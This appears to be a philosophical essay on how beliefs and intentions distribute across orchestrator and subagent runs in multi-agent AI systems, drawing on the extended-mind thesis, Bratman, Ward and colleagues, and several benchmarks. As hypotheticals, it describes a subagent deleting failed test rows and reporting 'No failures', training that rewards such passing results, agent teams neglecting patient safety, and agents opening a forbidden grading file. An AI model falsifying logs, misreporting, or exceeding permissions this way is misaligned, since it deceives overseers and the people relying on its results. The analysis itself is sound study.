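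The boundary between a run and its network is more stable. Whether we treat A2 as a whole or as a part, the network activity that picks out the pressure column isn't anyone's reason for believing anything. If Jurjako is right that there are several legitimate ways to relate personal and subpersonal explanations, a system with tiers may need one way for the step from run to run and another for the step from a run to its network. The boundary is also useful to the engineer. She can guard against a false report from A2 by having a second helper check the count, but if the model tends to lose its place in long tables, a second helper running the same model may make the same mistake.

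## When is a subagent's belief also the orchestrator's?

The engineer who traced the misread log entry could say which run had relied on which report without saying when subagent A's belief that 3 valves failed also became the orchestrator's. That depends partly on what "also" means. The orchestrator might have a separate belief with the same content, as when two neighbours both believe that the shop is shut and one can change her mind without affecting the other. Or A's belief might literally be one of the orchestrator's own beliefs, so that any change in it would be a change in what the orchestrator believes.

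### Three models of a report

We can compare a subagent's report to testimony, to memory or to perception. The comparisons give different accounts of how the number 3 becomes the orchestrator's, and of who is at fault when the number is wrong. ("Fault" here means only that a run did its job badly, not that software deserves blame.)

On the testimony model, A is another agent that tells the orchestrator something, as a friend might tell you that your train leaves from platform 4. You come to believe it by accepting what he says, which you may not do if he is careless about trains. The orchestrator can likewise read "3 valves failed", suspect that A opened last month's log, and start another subagent to count again. If it accepts a wrong number, A may be at fault for misreading the log, the orchestrator for trusting a report it had reason to doubt, or both.

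On the memory model, the orchestrator holds A's findings the way you hold your home address in memory. You believe you live there even while thinking about something else, because the information is available whenever you need it. Nobody has to tell you your address, and you don't decide whether to accept it. If A's number is wrong, the orchestrator has misremembered, and it can't blame A, just as you can't excuse getting your address wrong by saying your memory misinformed you.

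On the perception model, A is like an eye or a pressure gauge. People normally believe what they see without considering whether to, unless something seems odd, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. An eye can malfunction but can't be careless, so the fault for a wrong number lies with whoever built or configured A, or with the orchestrator if it ignored signs of trouble.

Developers mostly describe reports in perceptual terms. Ruan and colleagues call what a subagent returns an observation, and write the orchestrator's next state as

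s₍t+1₎ = δ(s₍t₎, a₍t₎, o₍t₎),

where s₍t₎ is its present state, a₍t₎ its action and o₍t₎ the observation. In the framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents, programmers create a subagent as a special kind of tool, which sifts through material and returns only what is essential. But this vocabulary doesn't settle which model is right. The update rule δ could just as well discount a doubtful report, and people also need their eyes or ears to receive testimony. What matters is how the orchestrator treats the report once it has it.

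### Otto's notebook

The memory model may seem the least natural of the three, since A's findings are outside the orchestrator's context until A reports. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a belief can be outside its owner's head. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

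A critic could say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds "one step too many" to every explanation of Otto's actions, because he uses the notebook as constantly as Inga uses her memory.

Brie Gertler points out that their case has two parts. One extends a person's *processing* to things like a calculator she always carries, and the other, which is more contentious, extends her *beliefs*. We could accept that A's work on the log is part of how the system checks valves and still deny that the orchestrator believes whatever A has found. Even the claim about processing needs an argument. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Roth 2015) cites the "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that pen and paper are part of a cognitive process because they enable it.

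Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is just like Otto except that his notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. He believes it is there, so changing the entry changes the belief. We can test whether the orchestrator shares A's belief in the same way. Suppose that after reporting, A rereads the log and finds only 2 failures. The orchestrator's context still contains "3 valves failed", and it will reject the batch. An ordinary report therefore creates a second belief, which no longer depends on A's. The result could differ with a shared memory like that of Żywot and colleagues, which the orchestrator rereads before each step. If a subagent corrected the entry in time, the orchestrator would use the corrected number.

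Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make it clear his notebook holds his beliefs. The table applies them to A's report, to A's transcript when the orchestrator hasn't read it, and to the memory that Żywot and colleagues use.

| Condition | A's report | A's unread transcript | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant | Met once the report is in the orchestrator's context | Not met | Met, since the orchestrator reads it before each step |
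| The information is directly available without difficulty | Met | Usually not met | Met |
| Otto automatically endorses what he finds there | Depends on the system | Not tested, since the orchestrator finds nothing | Probably met |
| Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | Not met, since A endorsed it | Not met | Not met for entries that subagents wrote |

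Transcripts are easier to access in some systems than in others. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes a prompt that tells the orchestrator to resume an existing subagent if that subagent already has relevant context. Such an orchestrator could resume A and ask which valves failed. Clark and Chalmers describe a woman, Lucy, who they say still believes what is stored in her memory despite her poor connection to it. They would be more reluctant to say this if she needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it. Resuming A seems closer to the psychotherapist case, because A has to reread its working and decide what to say.

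The third condition, automatic endorsement, may serve a different purpose from the others. Dotto, a character in *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though the names are always right. We would presumably say that the names are in his memory but that he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a shared memory may still be an orchestrator's own even if the orchestrator distrusts one of the entries and so doesn't believe it.

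The fourth condition, that the information was consciously endorsed in the past, is the hardest for a subagent's findings to meet. Subagent A endorsed the number but the orchestrator did not, and nobody knows whether either of them does anything consciously. Clark and Chalmers doubt that this condition is necessary, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with their memories. If the condition is dropped, the shared memory probably qualifies as holding the orchestrator's beliefs, but if it is kept, only entries that the orchestrator wrote itself could qualify.

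"The Extended Mind" also allows that one person's beliefs can be partly in another person. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might store beliefs for the other as a notebook would, and a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite dishes. This requires a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. A subagent that reports once and stops is more like a stranger we ask for directions. A long-running subagent that the orchestrator consults at every step could be more like the partner.

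However, the memory model would leave little difference between the orchestrator and the whole system. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself extends into his notebook. If A's findings are part of the orchestrator's memory, the orchestrator likewise extends into A, and by the same reasoning into any other subagent or file it uses in this way.

### One finding in three places

In the original valve example, A reports the 3 failures. On all three models, the orchestrator can believe that 3 valves failed, but the models differ on when that belief begins. On the testimony model, it begins when the orchestrator accepts the report. On the perception model, it begins when the orchestrator takes in the report without noticing anything odd. On the memory model, the orchestrator could have had the belief earlier, if it could have got the number from A at any time.

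Suppose A counts the failures but reports only "Test log checked". The number is in A's transcript, which the orchestrator never sees. On the testimony model, nobody has told the orchestrator the number, and A is at fault for leaving out the one fact it was asked to find. On the memory model, the number is like an address in a notebook that Otto can't open, so the orchestrator doesn't believe it. On the perception model, A registered the failures, but the signal didn't reach the orchestrator. The number also fails Stich's tests for a belief of the orchestrator's.

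In the valve system, A's transcript states the finding plainly, but the finding doesn't reach the run that answers the buyer. This differs from the case of people who can't put the content of some of their mental states into words. Philosophers do ascribe such states to people, and Drayson (2023), in *The fragmented mind*, distinguishes personal-level from subpersonal-level accounts of them. The comparison therefore gives little support to saying that the whole system knew *implicitly*.

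In another variant, A writes "3 valves failed" to a shared file and reports only that it has finished. The orchestrator could open the file with one command but doesn't, and tells the buyer that it knows of no failures. On the testimony model, the file is like an unopened letter from A. The orchestrator doesn't believe its contents, though it is at fault if it had reason to expect news. On the perception model, the orchestrator is like a driver who doesn't look at the fuel gauge.

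The memory model is harder to apply to the unopened file, because the answer depends on whether the orchestrator usually reads the file before answering. If it usually does and skipped it this once, it resembles someone who knows a friend's birthday but forgets to send a card. It believed that 3 valves had failed and didn't use the belief. If it rarely opens the file, it doesn't meet the condition of constant use. Clark and Chalmers say that when someone often acts without consulting a store of information, its contents count less clearly as her beliefs. Two orchestrators could therefore leave the same file unread and give the buyer the same answer, though only one of them believed that 3 valves had failed.

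The table shows whether, under each model, the orchestrator and the whole system also hold the subagent's belief. It assumes that a whole system can have beliefs.

| Where the finding is | Testimony | Memory | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A's report | The orchestrator believes it after accepting the report. The system does too, much as a firm knows what its manager has learned from a clerk. | Both believe it, perhaps even before the report. | Both believe it once the orchestrator takes the report in. |
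| Only in A's transcript | The orchestrator doesn't believe it. The system is like a firm in which only a clerk knows. | Neither believes it, unless the orchestrator can easily get at the transcript. | Neither believes it, though part of the system has registered it. |
| In a shared file that the orchestrator doesn't open | The orchestrator doesn't believe it. The system is like a firm with an unopened letter. | Both believe it if the orchestrator normally uses the file, but not if it rarely does. | Neither believes it, because the orchestrator didn't look. |

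Under every model, A being part of the system is not enough to make A's belief the whole system's belief. The testimony model is the most open to dispute, since people disagree about whether a firm knows what only a clerk knows. A further question is what a system knows when several runs each hold part of an answer.

### What orchestrators do with reports

Researchers have begun to measure how orchestrators use what subagents return, though no measure fits any of the three models exactly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, gave more than twenty models the role of orchestrator over seven subagents, which they call executors. They built 679 tasks backwards from known answers, so that each step had a checkpoint, a short piece of information that the system should have found by then. One of their measures, which they call faithfulness, is the share of the previous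 checkpoint's words that appear in the orchestrator's next query:

Faithfulness₍t₎ = |words(c₍t−1₎) ∩ words(q₍t₎)| / |words(c₍t−1₎)|,

where c₍t−1₎ is the previous checkpoint and q₍t₎ the new query. (A pronoun that refers to the right thing can also count.) Scores ranged from 58.2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to just under 70 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The faithfulness score measures whether an orchestrator repeats a subagent's finding, not whether it accepts the finding or relies on it. A score of about two-thirds therefore doesn't mean that orchestrators believe two-thirds of what their subagents tell them. Suppose the checkpoint is "3 valves failed". If the orchestrator next writes "Check again whether 3 valves failed", it scores 100 per cent while doubting the finding. If it writes "Draft a letter rejecting the batch", it scores zero, even if it wrote this because of the failures. The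 score also has little to do with success. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 44.1 per cent, with a faithfulness score of 66.2 per cent, whereas Kimi K2 completed 10.1 per cent with a score of 69.4 per cent.

Another of their experiments is more informative because it changed what the executors returned. Zhu and colleagues measured the orchestrator's uncertainty about which executor to call next by the entropy

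H = −Σ p₍i₎ log₂ p₍i₎,

where p₍i₎ is the probability that it calls executor i. H is zero when the orchestrator is certain, and about 2.8 when all seven executors are equally likely. They then fitted a curve to the way H changed during a task. One parameter of the curve, the size of its early swings, was 3.16 in ordinary runs. It fell to 0.49 when they replaced the executors' outputs with correct evidence, and rose to 9.85 when they inserted noise. What the executors returned therefore made a large difference to how settled the orchestrator was about its next step. A fitted parameter is indirect evidence, though, and can't show which reports the orchestrator believed.

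In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten orchestrator models on 400 samples from eight kinds of task. They barred the orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself and hid part of the task from it, so it depended heavily on its subagents. A language model then judged how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the pieces and combined the results. The orchestrators consistently scored lowest on combining results, and these scores dropped most when they had to write a long survey or fill in a table from many web searches. The scores are a model's judgements, and a low score for combining can reflect incoherent text as well as a neglected finding. Still, they suggest that getting a report into the orchestrator's context is easier than getting the orchestrator to use it properly.

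An orchestrator's own reasoning may be part of the problem. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 got 25.1 per cent of steps right at a high reasoning setting and 30.2 per cent at a low one. They think the long reasoning crowded out the executors' outputs. If so, a report can be in the context and still be less available than the memory model requires.

Żywot and colleagues found the opposite with a small orchestrator. Letting it reason raised its accuracy on GAIA from 12.7 to 23.0 per cent. Their orchestrator reads brief entries instead of long logs, which could explain the difference. Once it could reason, replacing its subagents with much smaller models no longer lowered the score. It may have become better at spotting bad reports, or it may have depended less on its subagents, since it also made fewer tool calls.

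Acceptance alone can make a large difference to what agents do. In an experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), a source told agents the same scripted falsehood in every run, and the experimenters varied only whether the agents were set to trust the source. Agents that trusted it performed about 900 futile acts per run because of the falsehood, and agents that distrusted it performed none. The falsehood reached the agents in both conditions but guided their actions only when they accepted it, as we would expect on the testimony model. However, the source was an oracle that the agents consulted, not a subagent, and the experimenters fixed the level of trust, so we can't infer how much an orchestrator would trust A.

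*SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system built on a similar assumption. Its main agent can't watch a subagent work, so each report must cite a source for every important conclusion to help the main agent tell supported claims from invented ones. For the valve check, A could write "3 valves failed (log entries 12, 27 and 31)", and the orchestrator could have another subagent look at those entries. Many systems give the orchestrator less evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes two training methods that combine subagents' results by summary and criticises such summaries as "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the methods it covers explicitly models how uncertain a subagent's claim is. If A was unsure about valve 31, the orchestrator might never find out, and we could hardly fault it for accepting A's count.

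Zhu and colleagues also studied who was at fault when systems failed. In four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, annotators attributed 67.7 per cent of the failures to the orchestrator and 32.3 per cent to the executors. In a system that retrieved and summarised documents, the orchestrator's share was 79 per cent, and it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Dividing the fault makes little sense on the memory model, where an executor's mistake would be the orchestrator's own. The figures may overstate the orchestrator's share, since, as Zhu and colleagues note, an orchestrator that makes up for an executor's mistake takes on extra work and may fail as a result.

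### Anthropic's rules for reports

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. These are Anthropic, the businesses and developers who build on Claude, and users. When one run of Claude delegates to others, the orchestrator acts as a developer or user towards each subagent. The subagents have no such authority over the orchestrator, which should treat their outputs as "conversational inputs", along with documents, search results and the results of tool calls.

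Claude should use its judgement about all such inputs. It might trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be sceptical about an unreliable website. If an input contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not commands. Suppose A's report ends with "Return valve 31 today". The orchestrator should treat this as A's recommendation and decide what to do based on what the buyer wants.

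The general requirement to judge how far a source deserves belief, and to keep its advice separate from one's own decisions, fits the testimony model best. It fits the memory model poorly. When Otto reads "Buy milk" in his notebook, he normally just buys milk, because he wrote the note himself and endorsed it at the time. The trust that Claude may place in a reliable tool is closer to perception, since Claude can rely on the tool until something seems wrong.

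The constitution also has a category for other AI agents that take part in a conversation without being Claude's principals, such as one negotiating for someone else, but Anthropic doesn't use it for what subagents return. The orchestrator should treat A as an agent when instructing it but treat A's report more like a document. This doesn't count against the testimony model, because people give testimony in documents too, and a letter can be doubted as easily as a spoken claim.

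The rules describe how Claude should treat a report, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended. If an orchestrator copies "3 valves failed" into its answer without considering whether A could be wrong, the perception model fits its behaviour better than the testimony model does. By Anthropic's standard, the orchestrator would then share the fault for a wrong number if A's report contained signs of a mistake.

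## Whose intentions and reasoning are at work in a delegated task?

An orchestrator that reads "Return valve 31 today" as a recommendation keeps that decision for itself. It gives other decisions away whenever it delegates, because an instruction usually names a result and leaves the means to the subagent. Imagine that the orchestrator doesn't ask subagent A to count the failures, but tells it to obtain a passing result from the test log. A deletes the rows for the 3 failed valves and reports "No failures in the log", and the orchestrator tells the buyer that the batch meets the contract. The orchestrator never mentioned deleting anything, yet A would have left the log alone without its instruction. So the orchestrator may have intended the deletion, foreseen it without intending it, or merely caused it. ("Intend" can have the same modest sense here as "believe" has had so far.)

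### Plans with gaps

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, which usually start out incomplete. You can decide on Monday to visit your sister on Saturday without deciding how to get there. You then have to work out how to travel, and the decision rules out conflicting plans, such as accepting a lunch invitation for that day. By Friday you need a sub-plan, perhaps to take the ten o'clock train, or the visit won't happen.

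Delegation looks similar, except that someone else fills the gaps in your plan. The orchestrator plans to find out whether the batch meets the contract and fills in the plan with smaller tasks, and A fills in its own task with steps such as opening the log. Bratman's traveller fills the gap in her own plan, so she intends the means she settles on. But if you ask a friend to get you a ticket for a sold-out concert and he steals one, he intended the theft and you didn't, even though it filled a gap in your plan to get a ticket.

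Bratman distinguishes what people intend from what they expect by comparing two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill children in the school next door. The other wants to kill the children to terrorise the enemy. Both expect the deaths, but only the second pilot has to work out how to bring them about, and only he would change his plan if he heard the school was empty.

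By this standard, A intends the deletion, because it would try again if its first command removed only two of the three rows. The orchestrator keeps track of the result but not the rows. If A reported that the batch had failed, the orchestrator would presumably send A back or start another subagent. It therefore intends a passing result, but nothing so far suggests that it intends the deletion.

### A counterfactual test

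Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a related idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

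In the formal version, π is the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses what to do), π̂ is an alternative policy, and U is how good things are from the agent's point of view. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E₍π₎[U] ≤ E₍π̂₎[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set would do. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y came about regardless. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent's reason for preferring π was to bring about Y. Requiring the smallest such set keeps side-effects like Alice's car out of it. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, because a spy may intend to send submarines east when the minefield is in the east and west when it is in the west.

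A passes this test, as it passed Bratman's. If the failed rows were going to disappear anyway, leaving the log alone would serve A's purpose just as well. Deleting the rows also changes the file's last-modified date, but if that date were certain to change anyway, A would have no more reason to leave the rows in place. The new date is therefore a side effect.

The test is trickier for the orchestrator. Suppose the alternative instruction is "Count the failures", and A is guaranteed to delete the rows even when told only to count. A would then find no failures and the orchestrator would get its passing result, which seems to make the deletion intended after all. Ward and colleagues avoid such conclusions by applying the test to the world as the agent believes it to be. They discuss a well-known case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian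 who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he believed the pedestrian was somebody else, so he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian.

What the orchestrator intended therefore depends on what it expected A to do when it wrote the instruction.

| What the orchestrator expects | Verdict of the counterfactual test | Verdict on Bratman's account |
|---|---|---|
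| A will retest the three valves. Deletion doesn't come into it. | It merely caused the deletion. | The same |
| A will retest them and save the new readings over the old ones. | It foresaw the loss of the old rows but didn't intend it. | The same |
| A will either retest the valves or delete the rows. | It intended the deletion if that is what A does. | It left the means open, and so hadn't settled on deletion. |
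| A will delete the rows. | It intended the deletion as a means. | The same, if it chose the instruction for that reason |

The two accounts disagree only about the third row. Ward and colleagues allow for an agent that acts for several reasons at once, such as a donor who gives to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but wouldn't give for any one of these alone. The orchestrator's instruction is worth writing because A will retest in some circumstances and delete in others. Removing either possibility would make the instruction less attractive, so under their test both are intended, each in its own circumstances. On Bratman's account, the orchestrator doesn't intend the deletion, because it has adopted no plan to delete anything. An operator who worries about orchestrators that demand results and don't ask how may prefer the stricter verdict. But it would be natural to call such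 an orchestrator reckless rather than say it intended the deletion.

Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects the agent is almost certain will happen. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By that standard, the orchestrator in the second row also intended the loss of the old readings.

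### Testing an orchestrator from outside

When an engineer doesn't know what the orchestrator expected, they can use a behavioural definition of intention from Ward and colleagues. An observer guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, the agent intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once, and it responded to a question about breakfast with a riddle about a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 dropped the riddle when the user's question already contained "banana", but kept trying to get the user to say "banana" when the question contained "apple" instead. By this definition, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

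The engineer could similarly rerun the orchestrator with a note in its context that the failed rows are already gone. If it no longer asked for a passing result, that would be some evidence that it had intended the rows to be removed. But the note might have other effects. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Merely mentioning deleted test results may likewise make an orchestrator more careful.

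The behavioural definition gives a different result for the whole system. If the log already showed no failures, the system would delete nothing, so by this definition it intended the deletion even if the orchestrator didn't know about it. But this result is weak. Ward and colleagues say that the definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems that adapt their behaviour, and that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as rationally pursuing something. They also formalise it only for a single decision. Here the orchestrator decided what to write and A decided what to delete, each without seeing the other's reasoning. Applying the definition to the system means treating these as one decision, which assumes that the system is a single agent.

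### Moore's subpersonal intentions

Someone might say that the system intended the deletion subpersonally, through A. Drayson notes that Michael Moore's theory of criminal law already includes "subpersonal intentions". Moore holds that an act is a bodily movement caused by a volition, which he takes to be a kind of intention to move one's body. When a driver brakes for a child, her volition to press the pedal carries out her larger intention to stop, though she is thinking about the child, not her foot. Bratman objected that intentions have to meet rational demands that volitions don't, such as fitting with one's other plans. Moore replied that not all intentions meet these demands either.

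If Moore is right about this, an intention could help carry out a person's plan without being subject to the checks she applies to her plans as a whole. A's intention to delete the rows is like a volition in this respect. It carries out the orchestrator's plan to get a passing result, but the orchestrator never compares that intention with its other aims, such as giving the buyer a true answer.

The comparison breaks down over who fills the gap. A volition to press the pedal has no view of its own about whether stopping is a good idea. A read the instruction, had other ways to respond, and could have reported that no honest method would produce a pass. We can cite A's intention to explain how the system came to delete the rows, and this would be a subpersonal explanation in Drayson's sense. But it would be an explanation by a state that A could have reconsidered, so calling the intention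 subpersonal doesn't make it part of the orchestrator's act in the way that a volition is part of the driver's. (The rules by which courts ascribe intentions to companies don't depend on volitions.)

### Three votes and a conclusion

Reasoning raises a similar problem, because a system can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose the orchestrator now gives all three subagents the log and the contract, and asks each to judge the whole matter. They agree that the buyer should reject the batch if more than 2 valves failed and the contract's limit of 2 applies to it, and should otherwise accept it. But valve 31 is a borderline case, and a contract clause may exempt trial batches from the limit.

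| | Did more than 2 valves fail? | Does the limit apply? | Should the buyer reject the batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent B | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each subagent's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts on questions connected in this way if it allows every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members equal weight, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question.

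A group can avoid this problem by giving up the last condition. The subagents could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but then the system would reject the batch even though two of the three would accept it. Or they could vote only on the conclusion, in which case the system would accept the batch but have no agreed reasons to give the buyer.

Pettit and List take the first option as a mark of group agency. A group that has to act on its past judgements and defend them to others must avoid contradicting itself, so it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. With a third premise, the group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. If each of three subagents doubts a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one, and the group rejects the batch although all three subagents would accept it. When ordinary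 code counts these votes and prints "Reject", no run of a model has reached that conclusion. This is about as strong a case as there is, in a delegating system, for reasoning that belongs to the whole and to none of its parts.

### One agent with advisers

An orchestrator that decides alone avoids the dilemma. It reads the three reports, asks why B thinks the contract exempts the batch, perhaps has someone check valve 31 again, and then judges each premise and the conclusion itself. It may still contradict itself, but no voting rule forces it to. It could also disagree with all three subagents if it noticed a page of the contract that they had overlooked. In the theorem's terms, it has abandoned equal weight, because it treats the subagents' judgements only as evidence for its own.

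Ruan and colleagues build this arrangement into AORCHESTRA, where only the orchestrator can end the task with an answer. Such a system looks more like one agent with advisers than a committee. We can ask what the advisers think, but the reasoning from their reports to the verdict takes place in one context, and if anyone in the system rejects the batch, it is the orchestrator.

In the original valve example, nobody votes, since A alone counts the failures and B alone reads the contract. List and Pettit discuss groups whose members settle different premises in this way, and they don't think this division of work prevents the group from being an agent. Whose reasoning decides the case depends on whether the orchestrator can question a premise. If the designers require it to take 3 and 2 as settled and apply a fixed rule, it does no more than the vote-counting code did. A's count is only advice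 if the orchestrator may doubt it and order another. So two systems with the same arrangement of orchestrator and subagents can differ in whose reasoning decides, and so can one system at different times, if its orchestrator sometimes weighs the reports and sometimes just combines them.

### How a team can lose an aim

If a team of runs always aimed at whatever each of them would aim at alone, it would matter less who decides. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams do this by comparing a single agent with a team of nine on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight pieces, and eight coders worked in a shared folder but couldn't message each other. The experimenters ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

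In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal, to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. That alone cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 the business goal allowed for all 100 patients. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

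The teams gave up much more safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models don't always make worse teams, though. When the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team behaves on another task.

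Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Across 1,054 runs, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a safety scale from 0 to 1. The difference shrank to 0.039 once the analysis adjusted for these three behaviours. The experimenters assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

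These results make it hard to say that the team intended to miss patients. A coder that writes its module to specification intends a working module. If nobody runs the whole program, the team merely causes the missed patients. Some agents saw the harm but ignored it, explained it away or called it another agent's job. They foresaw that patients would be missed and let it happen, though a single agent on the same model would more often have treated this as a problem to solve. But the manager had divided the plan so that no sub-plan covered the safety of the finished program, and developers usually want a coder to stay within its assigned piece.

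The remedies that worked gave the missing aim to a particular agent. The most reliable one made a single coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any file, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Appointing a safety lead without written requirements worked on some models and less well on others. Reviews, group chats and telling every coder that it was responsible did not reliably close the gap. In a separate test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

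One failed remedy is a problem for the picture of one agent with advisers. The experimenters told coders to refer any safety concern to the manager, which would decide what to do. This gave the manager, already in the orchestrator's position, the responsibility as well, but the gap remained. The manager could read files and run commands but couldn't edit anything, and it depended on coders to notice a problem first. An orchestrator that hands out parts of a task and collects the results has advisers only if it also judges the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

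### Training only the orchestrator

In those teams, every agent had the same training, but some developers train only the orchestrator. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned an orchestrator to imitate expert examples of dividing and delegating tasks, and report an 11.51 per cent improvement in how often it answered GAIA questions correctly at the first attempt. In another experiment, they left the model unchanged and had a second model rewrite the orchestrator's instructions after each round of attempts, which improved the results by 3.03 per cent and cut the average cost by 18.5 per cent. In both cases, the subagents stayed the same and the orchestrator learned to use them better.

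Kimi, the brand under which the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases its models, did this on a larger scale with K2.5 in 2026. K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents at once. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the subagents to players, and explains that only the coach learns. One reason for training this way is that a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well, so it is hard to know which of them to reward. The orchestrator's reward was

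r = λ₁r₍parallel₎ + λ₂r₍finish₎ + r₍perf₎,

where r₍perf₎ measures how well the system did the whole task. The term r₍parallel₎ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tended to fall back on doing everything through a single agent. That creates a new temptation to start many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r₍finish₎ rewards it when subagents complete their tasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the success of the whole task.

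The frozen subagents still have aims in the modest sense. Earlier training produced their tendency to follow instructions and any reluctance they have to falsify a log. The new training changes what the orchestrator asks of them, so a system can acquire an aim that is in no run's plan. Suppose developers rewarded the valve system whenever a batch passed. The instruction "Count the failures" would often earn nothing, while "Obtain a passing result" would earn a reward each time A deleted the failed rows. Training would make the second wording more common, and r₍finish₎ would add to the effect, since a subagent that deletes the rows has completed its task.

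After enough of this training, the orchestrator might routinely ask for passing results and expect nothing in particular about how A would get them. By the counterfactual test, it wouldn't intend the deletions. The developers wouldn't have intended them either. Yet the orchestrator would have the habit *because* of the deletions, much as Beer's simulated agent moved towards circles because catching them had been useful to its ancestors. Kimi reports nothing of this kind, and careful developers would reward true verdicts instead of passing ones. But the case is a reason not to rely on the orchestrator's stated plan when we ask what a trained system is disposed to bring about. An engineer would have to look at what the subagents did in the rewarded runs.

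### A motive shared by many agents

In every system so far, one run gave the others their tasks, so the others had at least one plan to fill in. Now suppose that a buyer sets 100 agents to check one batch each, with no orchestrator. The agents can exchange messages, and 60 of them open a file that explains how the buyer grades their work, although she told them to leave it alone. An engineer reads the messages and concludes that these agents mainly wanted to find out how the grading worked, not to change their grades.

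A motive ascribed to 60 peers could belong to each of them separately, as when everyone in a crowd runs for the same bus, or it could be something they intended together. On Bratman's account, people share an intention when each intends that they do the thing together, partly because of what the others intend, and with sub-plans that fit. Two people who intend to paint a house together don't yet have sub-plans that fit if one will only paint it all red and the other only all blue. On this account, we can't tell whether the 60 shared an intention just from the fact that they all opened the file, because that depends on what each expected of the others.

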